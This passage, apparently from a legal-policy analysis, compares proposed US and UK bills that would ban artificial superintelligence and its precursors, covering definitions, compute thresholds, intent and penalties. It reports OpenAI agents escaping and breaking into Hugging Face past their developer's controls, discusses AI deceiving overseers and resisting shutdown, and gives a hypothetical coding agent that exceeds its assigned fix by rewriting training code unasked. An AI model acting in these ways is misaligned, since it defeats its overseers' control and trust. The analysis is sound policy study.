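The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because the agents got out. As far as is publicly known, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's test doesn't qualify because it was designed to test the agents' hacking skills. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The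 company's lawyers could contest both points.

The Code is easier to apply because it lists cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights among serious cybersecurity breaches. It requires signatories to report any such breach involving their models within five days. If the Act covered the model behind the agents, the attack would probably qualify regardless of how many people it might have killed.

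Both deadlines start only when the developer finds out about an incident. Sanders and Casar say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out about the attack, so neither deadline would have produced a warning while it was happening. A reporting rule depends on how well the company monitors its own systems, and none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for that monitoring.

### Amendments and pending bills

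The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package but left the duties in Article 55 unchanged. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began.

Asian rules do less to address loss of control. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but it does not single out loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, names the risk but is guidance that does not bind companies.

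Some New York legislators want to restore part of what the amendments removed. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the rewritten RAISE Act, proposed another *Act to amend the general business law*. It would order the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for companies' safety plans by July 2028. Having a plan would no longer be enough, because the plan would also have to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate lists the bill, *Senate Bill S10456*, as in committee. Under a separate State Senate bill, accredited outsiders would check whether companies follow their plans.

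California's law requires a state department to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. That decision gets harder as compute thresholds become outdated. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent reporting starts in 2028.

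## How to define superintelligence in a statute

Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence has to describe a machine that nobody has built, precisely enough that an engineer can tell before starting a project whether it is legal. By contrast, California's officials only have to decide which existing models are large enough to regulate.

A drafter can define superintelligence by what a system can do (ability), by the damage it could cause (outcome), by what went into training it (input), or by the kind of research its developers are doing (activity). The three main bills combine these in different ways.

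| | Hawley–Blumenthal (US) | Sanders–Casar (US) | Sobel (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI with all three of these traits: long autonomous operation, human-level or better performance in most domains, and the potential to modify itself in ways that escape control | AI that either outperforms people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
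| Kind of test | Ability | Ability or outcome | Outcome |
| Role of training compute | Above 10^26 operations, developers must join a testing programme | From 10^25 operations, the pause applies | Ministers monitor computing power; no threshold |
| Precursors | None | Six characteristics | Four skills, automated AI research, computing power |

### Three traits together, or one alone

The Hawley–Blumenthal text published by the U.S. Congress defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three traits. The AI must be able to work autonomously for "long stretches of time in open-ended environments", match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and have the potential to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

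Requiring all three excludes many systems. A highly capable system that answers one question and then stops doesn't work autonomously for long, and a computer virus that rewrites itself to avoid detection can't do most human tasks.

The wording is still loose. A system need only "potentially" have a capacity that "could plausibly" defeat oversight, so applying the definition takes one uncertain judgment on top of another. This does little harm in this bill because no company's duties depend on the definition. The duty to take part in tests depends on training compute, and the definition mainly sets out what the Department of Energy should look for.

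The bill's definition of loss of control is even wider, for the same reason. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, including deviating from rules set by human designers or operators. A customer-service chatbot that offered a discount its operator had forbidden would qualify. Only one of the seven mentions harm to humanity. A department collecting data can count too many incidents and sort them later, but in a criminal statute the same definition would make an ordinary bug evidence for the prosecution.

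The Sanders–Casar bill uses very similar language, with much greater consequences. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, repeats the phrase about matching or exceeding human cognitive performance almost word for word but drops the other two requirements. Broad ability alone would therefore make a system illegal, even if it never acted autonomously and could not alter itself.

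The summary also replaced "most" domains with "a broad range of" them. The sponsors had gone back to "most domains or tasks" by the time they introduced the bill, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is an improvement, since thirty professions could be a broad range and still be a small share of what people do. But "most" implies a count, and there is no agreed list to count from. Law, for example, might be one domain or forty. To make "most" precise, a drafter would have to attach a list of tasks or name a body to keep one.

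The September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" people, while Stan describes the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed them. A ban that included systems that match people would also cover artificial general intelligence, and so perhaps OpenAI's Astra.

Drafters also have to specify which humans AI is compared with. The Future of Life Institute's petition uses the best expert in each field. The Hawley–Blumenthal text and the September summary both refer only to human cognitive performance, which could mean that of the best expert, a competent professional or an average adult. If the standard is an average adult, who can't read an X-ray or draft a patent, a system could meet it in most skilled occupations while still being worse than the people who work in them.

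The Sanders–Casar bill has an alternative test for systems that are dangerous without being broadly intelligent. In the September summary, this test covered AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. According to Stan's account, the introduced version also covers the destruction of humanity. The September wording set an uneven threshold, because undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity. A system might undermine a government through a successful propaganda campaign, for example, without being anywhere near able to disempower humanity.

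### Damage to the state instead of intelligence

Sobel's bill sets no threshold for how intelligent a machine has to be. ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police.

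This definition requires neither a list of tasks nor a comparison with humans. It would also permit highly capable but harmless systems, such as one that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not defeat the state.

But the definition also covers some things that few people would call superintelligent. An adaptive computer virus that could disable the radio and dispatch systems of every police force in the country might well meet the test, even though it couldn't hold a conversation. Parliament might be glad to ban such a virus, but the prohibition would also bind the Crown. It could therefore restrict cyberweapons that Britain's own armed forces want to build, since a weapon designed to paralyse a foreign army could presumably do the same to a British one.

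The word "displace" is useful because it can cover passive loss of control. If ministers handed decisions to an AI until no official could take them back, the AI would have displaced the government without using force. The prosecution would still need to show that the system could cause serious damage to security as a result.

The word "can" is the hardest part of the definition. A model on a computer with no network connection can't do anything to the army, but the same model might be able to if someone gave it internet access and a bank account. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill deals with this partly through its phrase about easy modification. The British draft has no equivalent, so a developer could argue that its confined system falls outside the ban. Adding "or could do so if connected to external systems" would answer that argument.

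Even with a statutory definition, it would be hard to prove that a model meets it. No one can run a trial in which a model tries to overthrow the government, so evidence would have to come from lesser abilities that a laboratory can test, such as writing software. This is the main practical reason both bans also restrict precursors.

### The precursor lists

The Sanders–Casar bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Del Schlangen's article in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call reports three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy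 a system that shows even one of the six.

Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, self-modification alone is enough to make a system illegal. This goes well beyond Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier Senate bill, which treats self-modification as one of three traits that a superintelligence must combine, and counts it only when it threatens human control.

ControlAI's draft has four precursor skills, which ministers would have to write into regulations:

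- breaking into computer systems
- persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- developing dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or armed drones

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently", with no more than token human involvement. Under the draft, people who merely supply resources or carry out the system's orders don't count as being in control. This makes the British list narrower than the American one on weapons. A model that helps a trained chemist design a nerve agent would have a precursor characteristic in the United States, but in Britain it would have the skill only if it could direct the work itself, with the chemist following its instructions.

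ControlAI's British draft is also more careful about deception. A bare reference to deceiving humans would cover a poker program that bluffs. The draft limits manipulation to acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or to be materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security. It also exempts conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, such as persuading people to join a lawful march. Hawley and Blumenthal instead define "scheming" to cover only the deception of a system's own designers or operators, the kind that makes oversight fail.

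The money-making skill appears alongside hacking and weapons because an AI that can earn money can rent its own servers. But many companies are trying to build software agents that run a business with little supervision, and under a literal reading, an agent that earned enough to rent one server would have the skill.

ControlAI's draft would then require developers to avoid any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that an expert in evaluating AI would consider a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. "Meaningful" is little clearer than "material", but the definition does establish whose judgment counts. Ministers could also specify tests and thresholds, which courts would treat as evidence but not as conclusive proof.

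Defenders of such language fairly point out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made this argument, according to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Medicines law works this way, since no statute could list every unsafe drug. But a medicines regulator rules on a drug before the company sells it. Under a criminal ban with no approval step, the company has to guess what experts will later tell a court, and an American judge might strike the law down as too vague. The argument for expert definitions is therefore stronger when an expert body also gives rulings in advance.

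### Research as the trigger

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the use of AI to speed up AI research as an especially consequential field to watch. Both bans single it out, but the Sanders–Casar bill defines it by what the system can do, while the British draft defines it by what the developers are trying to do.

ControlAI defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". Because the definition is based on the objective, it would cover a laboratory that set out to automate its research even if the laboratory failed. The examples include choosing hypotheses, training and testing models, producing training data, designing reward mechanisms, running whole research projects, and designing specialised AI chips.

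An AI acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. Suppose an agent proposes a new training method. If a researcher reads and approves the proposal before the agent starts the experiment, the work is lawful. If the agent starts at once and the researcher only reads about it afterward, the AI has probably acted with material autonomy.

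This is a good legal threshold because investigators can check whether a company has crossed it. Approval leaves records, and a company's staff know how they organise their work but may not know how close their model is to superintelligence. The rule also doesn't become obsolete when training methods improve.

However, a company might avoid the draft's section on research by having one employee approve 400 proposals in an afternoon. The section on skills says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count, but the section on research doesn't repeat this. A court might read the idea in, though courts are usually reluctant to widen a criminal offence in that way. The section on research also contains a cross-reference to itself, which a committee could easily correct.

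The breadth of the examples is a more serious problem. A chip company would be doing restricted research if it let an AI lay out the circuits of its next AI processor without an engineer approving each stage. So would a firm whose agents generated practice questions to train a customer-service model. People who worry about recursive self-improvement don't usually mean either of these. A drafter could exclude many such cases by limiting the rule to research that aims to produce more capable general-purpose models.

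### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Training compute looks like the most precise of the four kinds of trigger. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens it trains on (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), and then by six. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, which are roughly two to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the model.

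A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

10^12 × (2 × 10^13) × 6 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is 20 per cent above the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold and 12 times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, which Stan reports as 10^25 operations or more. The developer could avoid the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by cutting the run by a sixth, to exactly 10^26 operations, because the bill covers only models that used more. The resulting model would probably be slightly weaker but not noticeably safer.

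Better methods cause a larger problem. Suppose researchers find ways to reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year. The model in the example would need 4 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 1.3 × 10^25 after two. A developer could reproduce it without crossing the 10^26 threshold after only two months, and without crossing 10^25 after about two years and three months. The rate of improvement is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

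| If the compute needed each year falls to | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| One third | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| One fifth | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^23 |

Even on the slowest of these assumptions, a threshold of 10^26 would miss a copy of the model within a year. Automated AI research could increase the rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which AI systems improve training methods, data and model designs much faster than human researchers do. This progress could be especially rapid because it doesn't require manufacturing more chips. A fixed compute threshold would then fail fastest in the situation that most worries the sponsors of these bills.

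A threshold can also be too broad, since a very large weather model could exceed 10^26 operations without endangering anyone.

One remedy is to let someone change the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary may propose a new definition of the covered models, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through much the same steps as a bill, so updating the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law. ControlAI's draft instead sets no threshold in the act. It defines compute as the capacity of hardware built or configured mainly for AI and leaves the details of monitoring to ministers.

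Physical inputs, such as the data centres in Sanders's moratorium bill, are simpler still. An inspector can see that a data centre is being built without knowing about parameters or tokens, but can't tell from the site what its computers will be used for.

Compute is still a good way to choose which developers to inspect, and a regulator can compare a company's compute figure with its electricity bills and chip purchases. But it is a poor definition of what to forbid, and the Sanders–Casar pause relies on it for something close to that.

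### A frontier model of late 2026 under each definition

Two measurements from this autumn help to show whether any of these bills would already apply to a leading model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

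**Hawley–Blumenthal.** A 27-hour task is more than three working days, which some judges would accept as a long stretch. But METR's figure measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI runs. The tasks are also mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, while the bill requires effective work in open-ended environments. A model that fails half the time may not be "effective" either.

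Whether today's models are broad enough to meet the definition depends on which humans they are compared with. A frontier model probably beats an average adult at most tasks that involve reading and writing. It would have more trouble matching a specialist in each field, and METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, can't settle that comparison. Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that models are helping to improve their successors, but they do so under supervision, and the bill refers to modifying or enhancing functions independently. A careful official would probably conclude that today's models don't yet have all three traits, though one who gave full weight to "potentially" and "can easily be modified" could disagree.

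Present models are unlikely to meet the Sanders–Casar bill's broad-ability test if it requires a system to beat professionals, and there is no good evidence that they could disempower humanity. But at least some leading models have one of the forbidden characteristics on the bill's precursor list, and possibly two. Schlangen reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is hard to see how a model that contributed to this would lack the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. OpenAI's agents also hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

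Nothing public suggests that a current model is an "artificial superintelligence system" under the draft, since breaking into Hugging Face is far short of defeating the British army or the police. The July agents do appear to have had the first precursor skill, because they gained access to another company's systems without a person directing the attack. Having the skill would not itself be an offence, but a British laboratory would commit one if it deliberately made its next model materially better at hacking.

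If Anthropic did its research in Britain, whether it counted as automated AI research would depend on when people approved it. A quarter of all research is arguably "a substantial extent". But supervision might mean a person approving each stage in advance or reading the results afterwards, and only approval in advance would keep the work outside the definition. The company's internal approval records could show which took place, but its percentage doesn't.

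The definitions of superintelligence that get the most attention would therefore cover little or nothing today, while the precursor lists would immediately affect leading companies.

### Whether the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw models already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would criminalize current AI because of what future AI might do. The sponsors' own September press release supports him. It said that today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden characteristics. He allows that people could argue over whether doubling the speed of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

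Supporters can reply that the bill is meant to reach this far. Sanders and Casar mentioned those abilities because they regard them as intolerable, and Casar himself drew reporters' attention to the ban on precursors. A law meant to stop development before superintelligence has to apply to systems that fall short of it. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. A model with a forbidden capability might therefore return to use once its developer had removed that capability.

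The reply works as a defence of the sponsors' consistency, but it leaves two practical difficulties. First, a model is good at AI research largely because it is good at programming and mathematics, so a developer can't remove the first ability without affecting the others. Second, the prohibition also covers possession, so everyone who had downloaded an open model might hold an illegal copy, and many would have no way to test it for six characteristics.

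There is also a political difficulty, because someone who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the same bill could remove the assistant they use at work. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. His first claim is true of the pause, which depends on training compute. But the precursor ban is a separate rule, and a model that could speed up drug discovery might well be able to speed up AI research too.

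The objection is largely right about what the text would do, but the sponsors could meet most of it by redrafting. They could exempt models released before a certain date and forbid anything materially more capable. This is close to the British approach, which restricts improvement but allows existing skills. They could also apply the precursor list only above a compute threshold, which would protect hobbyists and small firms, though the threshold would go out of date. Or they could give developers a fixed period to submit existing models to the new department, with no liability until it ruled on them.

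Casar seems to prefer cutting the bill down. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but as Schlangen noted, that bill uses the phrase only once and never defines it. Its closest substitute for a definition is the precursor on AI research, which may already cover leading models. A skinny bill would need its own definition, and the British rule requiring human approval before each stage is the most workable one in any current bill, provided that approval without real review doesn't count.

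## How to write a ban: forbidden acts, state of mind and penalties

After defining which systems a ban covers, the drafter has to decide what people may not do with them, what a defendant must have known or intended, and what penalties follow a conviction. The Sanders–Casar bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate, and the draft that ControlAI wrote for Sobel differ on all three.

### Building, keeping, paying for and running a system

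Stan reported that S. 5493 bans building or deploying superintelligence. According to Schlangen's article in Reason, the bill's wider rule on systems with a precursor trait also covers possession and funding, and applies even to internal deployment.

| Act | S. 5493 | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Building a system | Forbidden | Forbidden if intentional or reckless (section 7) |
| Releasing it | Forbidden | Forbidden if intentional (section 9) |
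| Running it inside the company | Forbidden for precursor systems | Forbidden if intentional, as "operating" a superintelligence (section 9) |
| Paying for it | Forbidden for precursor systems | Covered only as help with development |
| Keeping a copy | Forbidden for precursor systems | Not an offence |
| Letting AI do AI research | Covered by the ban on systems able to do it | A separate offence if intentional (section 14) |

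Internal use matters because a laboratory that automates its research does so on its own computers, perhaps months before it has anything to sell.

With a possession offence, prosecutors would not have to prove who trained a model they found on a server. The British draft does not include one, so someone could download a superintelligent system built abroad and keep it on a disk without committing an offence until they ran it.

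Prohibited funding is harder to define. A venture capitalist who pays for a training run is an obvious target, but anyone whose pension fund holds shares in Google's parent company also helps to pay for frontier AI. The two differ in how much they know about what their money funds.

The British development offence covers activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, whether or not one exists or is even possible. On a literal reading, a hobbyist with a gaming computer and a sincere plan would face the same maximum sentence as the head of a laboratory. Prosecutors would presumably not charge the hobbyist, but the drafter could exclude such cases by requiring a realistic prospect of success.

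The ban creates a more serious problem for safety testers, who sometimes train a model to be better at a dangerous task, such as hacking, to find out how dangerous it could become. Under ControlAI's draft, deliberately and materially improving such a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code or was an adjunct to other research. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so it could apply to the government's own AI Security Institute. The draft has no exemption even for testers chosen by the government. ControlAI had a reason to be strict, since laboratories could otherwise avoid the ban by describing their work as safety research.

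### Intent, recklessness and a presumption

Intent could be hard to prove under the British definition, which requires a system that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the state. Some companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and Meta named a research group Superintelligence Labs in 2025, but an executive could say that the company meant to build something obedient. Few defendants would admit to more than taking a risk, so most prosecutions would have to rely on recklessness.

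Under section 8 of the British draft, the prosecution must prove there was a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop a superintelligence or help to develop one. The prosecution must also prove that the person ignored that risk or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

Ordinary English criminal law is more lenient than the draft towards people who never thought about the risk. In 2003 the highest court, in *R v G*, quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop without realising that the fire would spread. Since then, recklessness has usually required the defendant to be aware of the risk. The draft goes back towards the older rule, so an expert who gave the danger no thought could still be guilty. It avoids the unfairness in the boys' case by comparing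 defendants with people who know as much as they do.

S. 5493 also covers reckless violations, which Schlangen considers one of its main faults. But American courts usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk, so an engineer who never considered the risk would be less likely to be found liable under that standard.

Under the British draft, the court must presume that there was a substantial risk if a person's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill or were materially connected with one. For example, if tests on a company's finished model found it much better at hacking than its predecessor, the prosecution would not have to prove that the work could have led to superintelligence.

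Without the presumption, every trial could turn into a dispute between scientists about whether superintelligence is feasible, and a jury would probably acquit. But a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, so the presumption might apply to almost every new frontier model.

It is also unclear whether a defendant could rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The next subsection, on breaches of safety rules, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The presumption lacks those words, and a prosecutor could argue that ControlAI left them out on purpose. Adding them would do little to weaken a strong prosecution case.

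The court must also consider any extra precautions the defendant took, but it must disregard those meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists rather than prevent its development. A laboratory that spent £100 million on a secure facility to contain its system could not cite the facility as evidence that it had been careful. This rule follows from the sponsors' view that nobody knows how to control such a system. A company that disagreed could not argue the point to a jury and would have to persuade Parliament instead.

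### Employees who did not mean to help

Section 22 of the British draft goes further than recklessness. If a company commits an offence, anyone who was partly responsible for it or took part in activities that contributed to it "is treated as having committed the offence". To escape liability, an employee must show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

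A contractor who wrote practice questions for a model without knowing its purpose would probably have a defense. A senior engineer who left the test reports unread would not, because they could have known. The draft therefore comes close to punishing employees for negligence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The practical argument for personal liability is that frontier research depends on a fairly small number of specialists, and liability gives each of them a reason to ask questions or refuse. The judge must consider a defendant's seniority, role and cooperation when setting the sentence. But staff who fear prosecution may hide accidents, which a government most needs to hear about.

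ControlAI tried to deal with this by requiring the minister to create two schemes. One would reduce the fear of prosecution for people who report accidents, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions. The other would give immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith. But the act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, while the minister would have six months to set up the schemes, so employees could be exposed to the offences for three months without the protections. The offence of automated AI research, by contrast, would have no content until the minister made regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for them.

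### What a conviction would cost

| | S. 5493 | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
| Companies | "Corporate death penalty" | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| The technology | Destruction of any superintelligence under a new department's supervision | Forfeiture and destruction of models, data, code and hardware |

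The 20-year maximum applies "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It is lighter than the main existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although Sanders and Casar describe it as similar to existing penalties for that conduct. Since 2004, a person who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon without authority has faced at least 25 years in federal prison, and possibly life. Twenty years is the maximum for a different offence, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme.

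The British fine for companies follows almost the same formula as the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's law on harmful internet content. Once turnover passes £180 million, the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover instead of a fixed sum, so a company with a turnover of £20 billion could have to pay £2 billion. If the company continued the offence, the court could add up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day, or about £2.7 million a day and £1 billion a year.

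A company that expected superintelligence to be worth hundreds of billions might accept those figures as a cost of doing business. Prison for its directors or the loss of its models would be harder to accept. But the forfeiture rule is severe. The court must order every relevant item, including hardware, to be forfeited and then destroyed, except where investigators need it as evidence. Many AI developers rent their chips, and the draft makes no exception for an innocent owner. The court also couldn't give the chips to a hospital instead of destroying them. A drafter could keep mandatory destruction for models and code, which are the dangerous part, and let the court decide what happens to the hardware.

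A "corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving a company or revoking its charter. It addresses the objection that rich companies can simply pay fines. But when a company closes, its assets normally go to its creditors, and a laboratory's most valuable asset may be the weights of the model that led to its conviction. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. For lesser systems, the summary mentions only removing dangerous capabilities, so the statute would need to keep those systems' weights out of a bankruptcy sale.

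The penalty may also be too severe to use. Google DeepMind belongs to a group that runs email and search for billions of people, and a prosecutor might hesitate to ask a court to dissolve the whole group over one research project. A power to split off and close only the AI business would be a more credible threat.

### A coding agent that speeds up training

Suppose that on a Friday an engineer at a London laboratory asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the software that feeds data to the company's chips. The agent fixes it. Over the weekend, without anyone asking it to, the agent also rewrites part of the training code and runs 40 short experiments to check its work. By Monday the company can train its next model in two-thirds of the time.

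Under the British draft, the engineer has probably committed no offence. Automated AI research is a crime only if it is intentional, and the engineer was trying to repair a fault. Faster training is not one of the four precursor skills, so it does not trigger the presumption of risk. That could change if the company used the time saved to train a model much better at hacking, because the engineer's work might be "materially connected" with the improvement. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable engineer would not have left the agent running. Its case would be stronger if the agent had done the same thing twice before and the company had told its staff to restrict it.

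On Monday the manager reads the results and tells the engineer to let the agent keep looking for improvements. The manager now intends an AI system to do AI research without a person approving each stage in advance. If that amounts to research "to a substantial extent", the manager and the company commit an offence, and so does the engineer who restarts the agent, now knowing what it does. One agent's research in a company of 500 researchers might not meet that test, and a jury would have to decide. But if the engineer reviews and approves each proposal before the agent acts on it, nobody commits this offence.

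If the same thing happened in California under S. 5493, reviewing the proposals would not help the laboratory. The bill forbids systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, however closely people supervise them, so the agent itself would be unlawful. On Friday the laboratory could fairly answer a charge of recklessness by saying that it had seen no sign of this ability, but by Monday it would know. Its lawyers could argue that training is only one part of research and that saving a third of the time is not a great acceleration. If they lost, the company would be guilty of possessing the agent as well as using it. The engineer might be guilty too, if running an employer's agent counts as deploying it.

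The British rule is better for engineers, who can comply by changing how they work. The American rule is harder to evade with paperwork, but engineers can comply only by giving up the tool. They also may not know that the tool is illegal until it shows an impressive capability.

### What cloning and weapons laws can teach a drafter

Britain's Parliament banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Britain's 1990 embryo law defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning bypasses. On 15 November 2001 the High Court held that the law did not cover cloned human embryos. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law 19 days later, before higher courts rejected the High Court's reading.

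The act defined its offence in one sentence. Anyone who placed in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation could go to prison for up to ten years. The act did not specify a state of mind, presumably because a doctor was unlikely to do this by accident. It did not ban research on cloned embryos, so scientists had little reason to oppose it. In England and Wales, prosecutions needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the public prosecution service. ControlAI's draft has no such requirement, so a campaign group could try to start a private prosecution against a laboratory.

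In July 2001 the US House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for a broader ban, which would have outlawed cloning human embryos for any purpose, including research. The Senate split between members who supported that ban and members who wanted to outlaw only the cloning of babies, and neither version passed. Congress has never made human cloning a federal crime, although hardly any of its members defended cloning babies.

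The British cloning act of 2001 forbade only the last step before a birth and left everything earlier to the ordinary rules on embryo research. The sponsors of the AI bills think the last step is too late, so they have to forbid some of the research. Their bills would also restrict work that some of the world's richest companies are already doing, whereas no large company in 2001 depended on cloning people.

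The US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 deals better with research that can serve good or bad ends. Anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon" can be imprisoned for up to life, but protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes are exempt. The exemption suits microbes because a vaccine laboratory may need the same germ as a terrorist. A similar exemption would defeat a ban on superintelligence, since every AI company says its purpose is peaceful.

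The US smallpox law is a closer precedent. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to knowingly possess or make the virus, whatever the purpose, unless the health secretary has authorised the work. A similar exemption would solve the British draft's problem with safety testers, because it would depend on official permission rather than the testers' stated aims. The statute also covers modified viruses that keep more than 85 per cent of the smallpox gene sequence. Congress could set that threshold because scientists had already sequenced the virus. A ban on superintelligence could not use a similar test, because nobody has a superintelligence to compare a suspicious model with.

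Congress also acted early on nuclear weapons, passing the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, about a year after the first test explosion. The act put the essential materials under government ownership and barred private people from making weapons without permission. Enriched uranium and plutonium are rare, and few people have an innocent reason to want them, which makes the ban easier to enforce. Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but ordinary businesses use them every day. The 1946 act let the government keep building bombs, while the British AI draft would apply its ban to the state as well, restricting government more than nuclear law has.

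### The skinny bill

Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would take the narrower approach that worked for cloning in Britain. In an interview quoted in Reason, Casar said the rule should last until people have better control of the situation, so it would pause one kind of research. Without the rest of S. 5493, it would presumably not apply to someone who only has an old model on a laptop.

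The effect of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend on how the law defines the term, which people often use to mean the full automation of research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, distinguishes full automation, which needs no human intervention, from the growing delegation of research to AI. According to the institute, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so a ban on full automation would stop nothing that companies do today. Companies could also keep one person in the process and claim that the ban does not cover them.

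A ban on delegation would immediately affect leading companies such as Anthropic. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Companies would fight such a ban much harder, and the Republican votes Casar hopes for might disappear.

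The weaker version could still be worth passing because it would settle the rule before anyone's business depended on breaking it, as Parliament did with cloning. But there may be little time to do this, as GovAI notes that some experts expect full automation within a few years. A middle course would be the British approval rule, with only companies that knowingly broke it committing an offence. Today's laboratories could keep using AI, though more slowly.

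Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill that would create a different set of crimes. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The bill would also create that agency and license frontier models. Its criminal penalties would apply to recognisable acts by two groups, employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

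An engineer knows whether they have switched off a log, and a prosecutor can prove it without asking a jury to judge how intelligent the model was. But a company could avoid the first offence by never installing a safeguard. Stan reports that the agency would set standards for kill switches and sealed test environments, which would help. In the July break-in, however, the agents themselves got past OpenAI's controls, so an offence limited to employees who disable safeguards would not have covered it.

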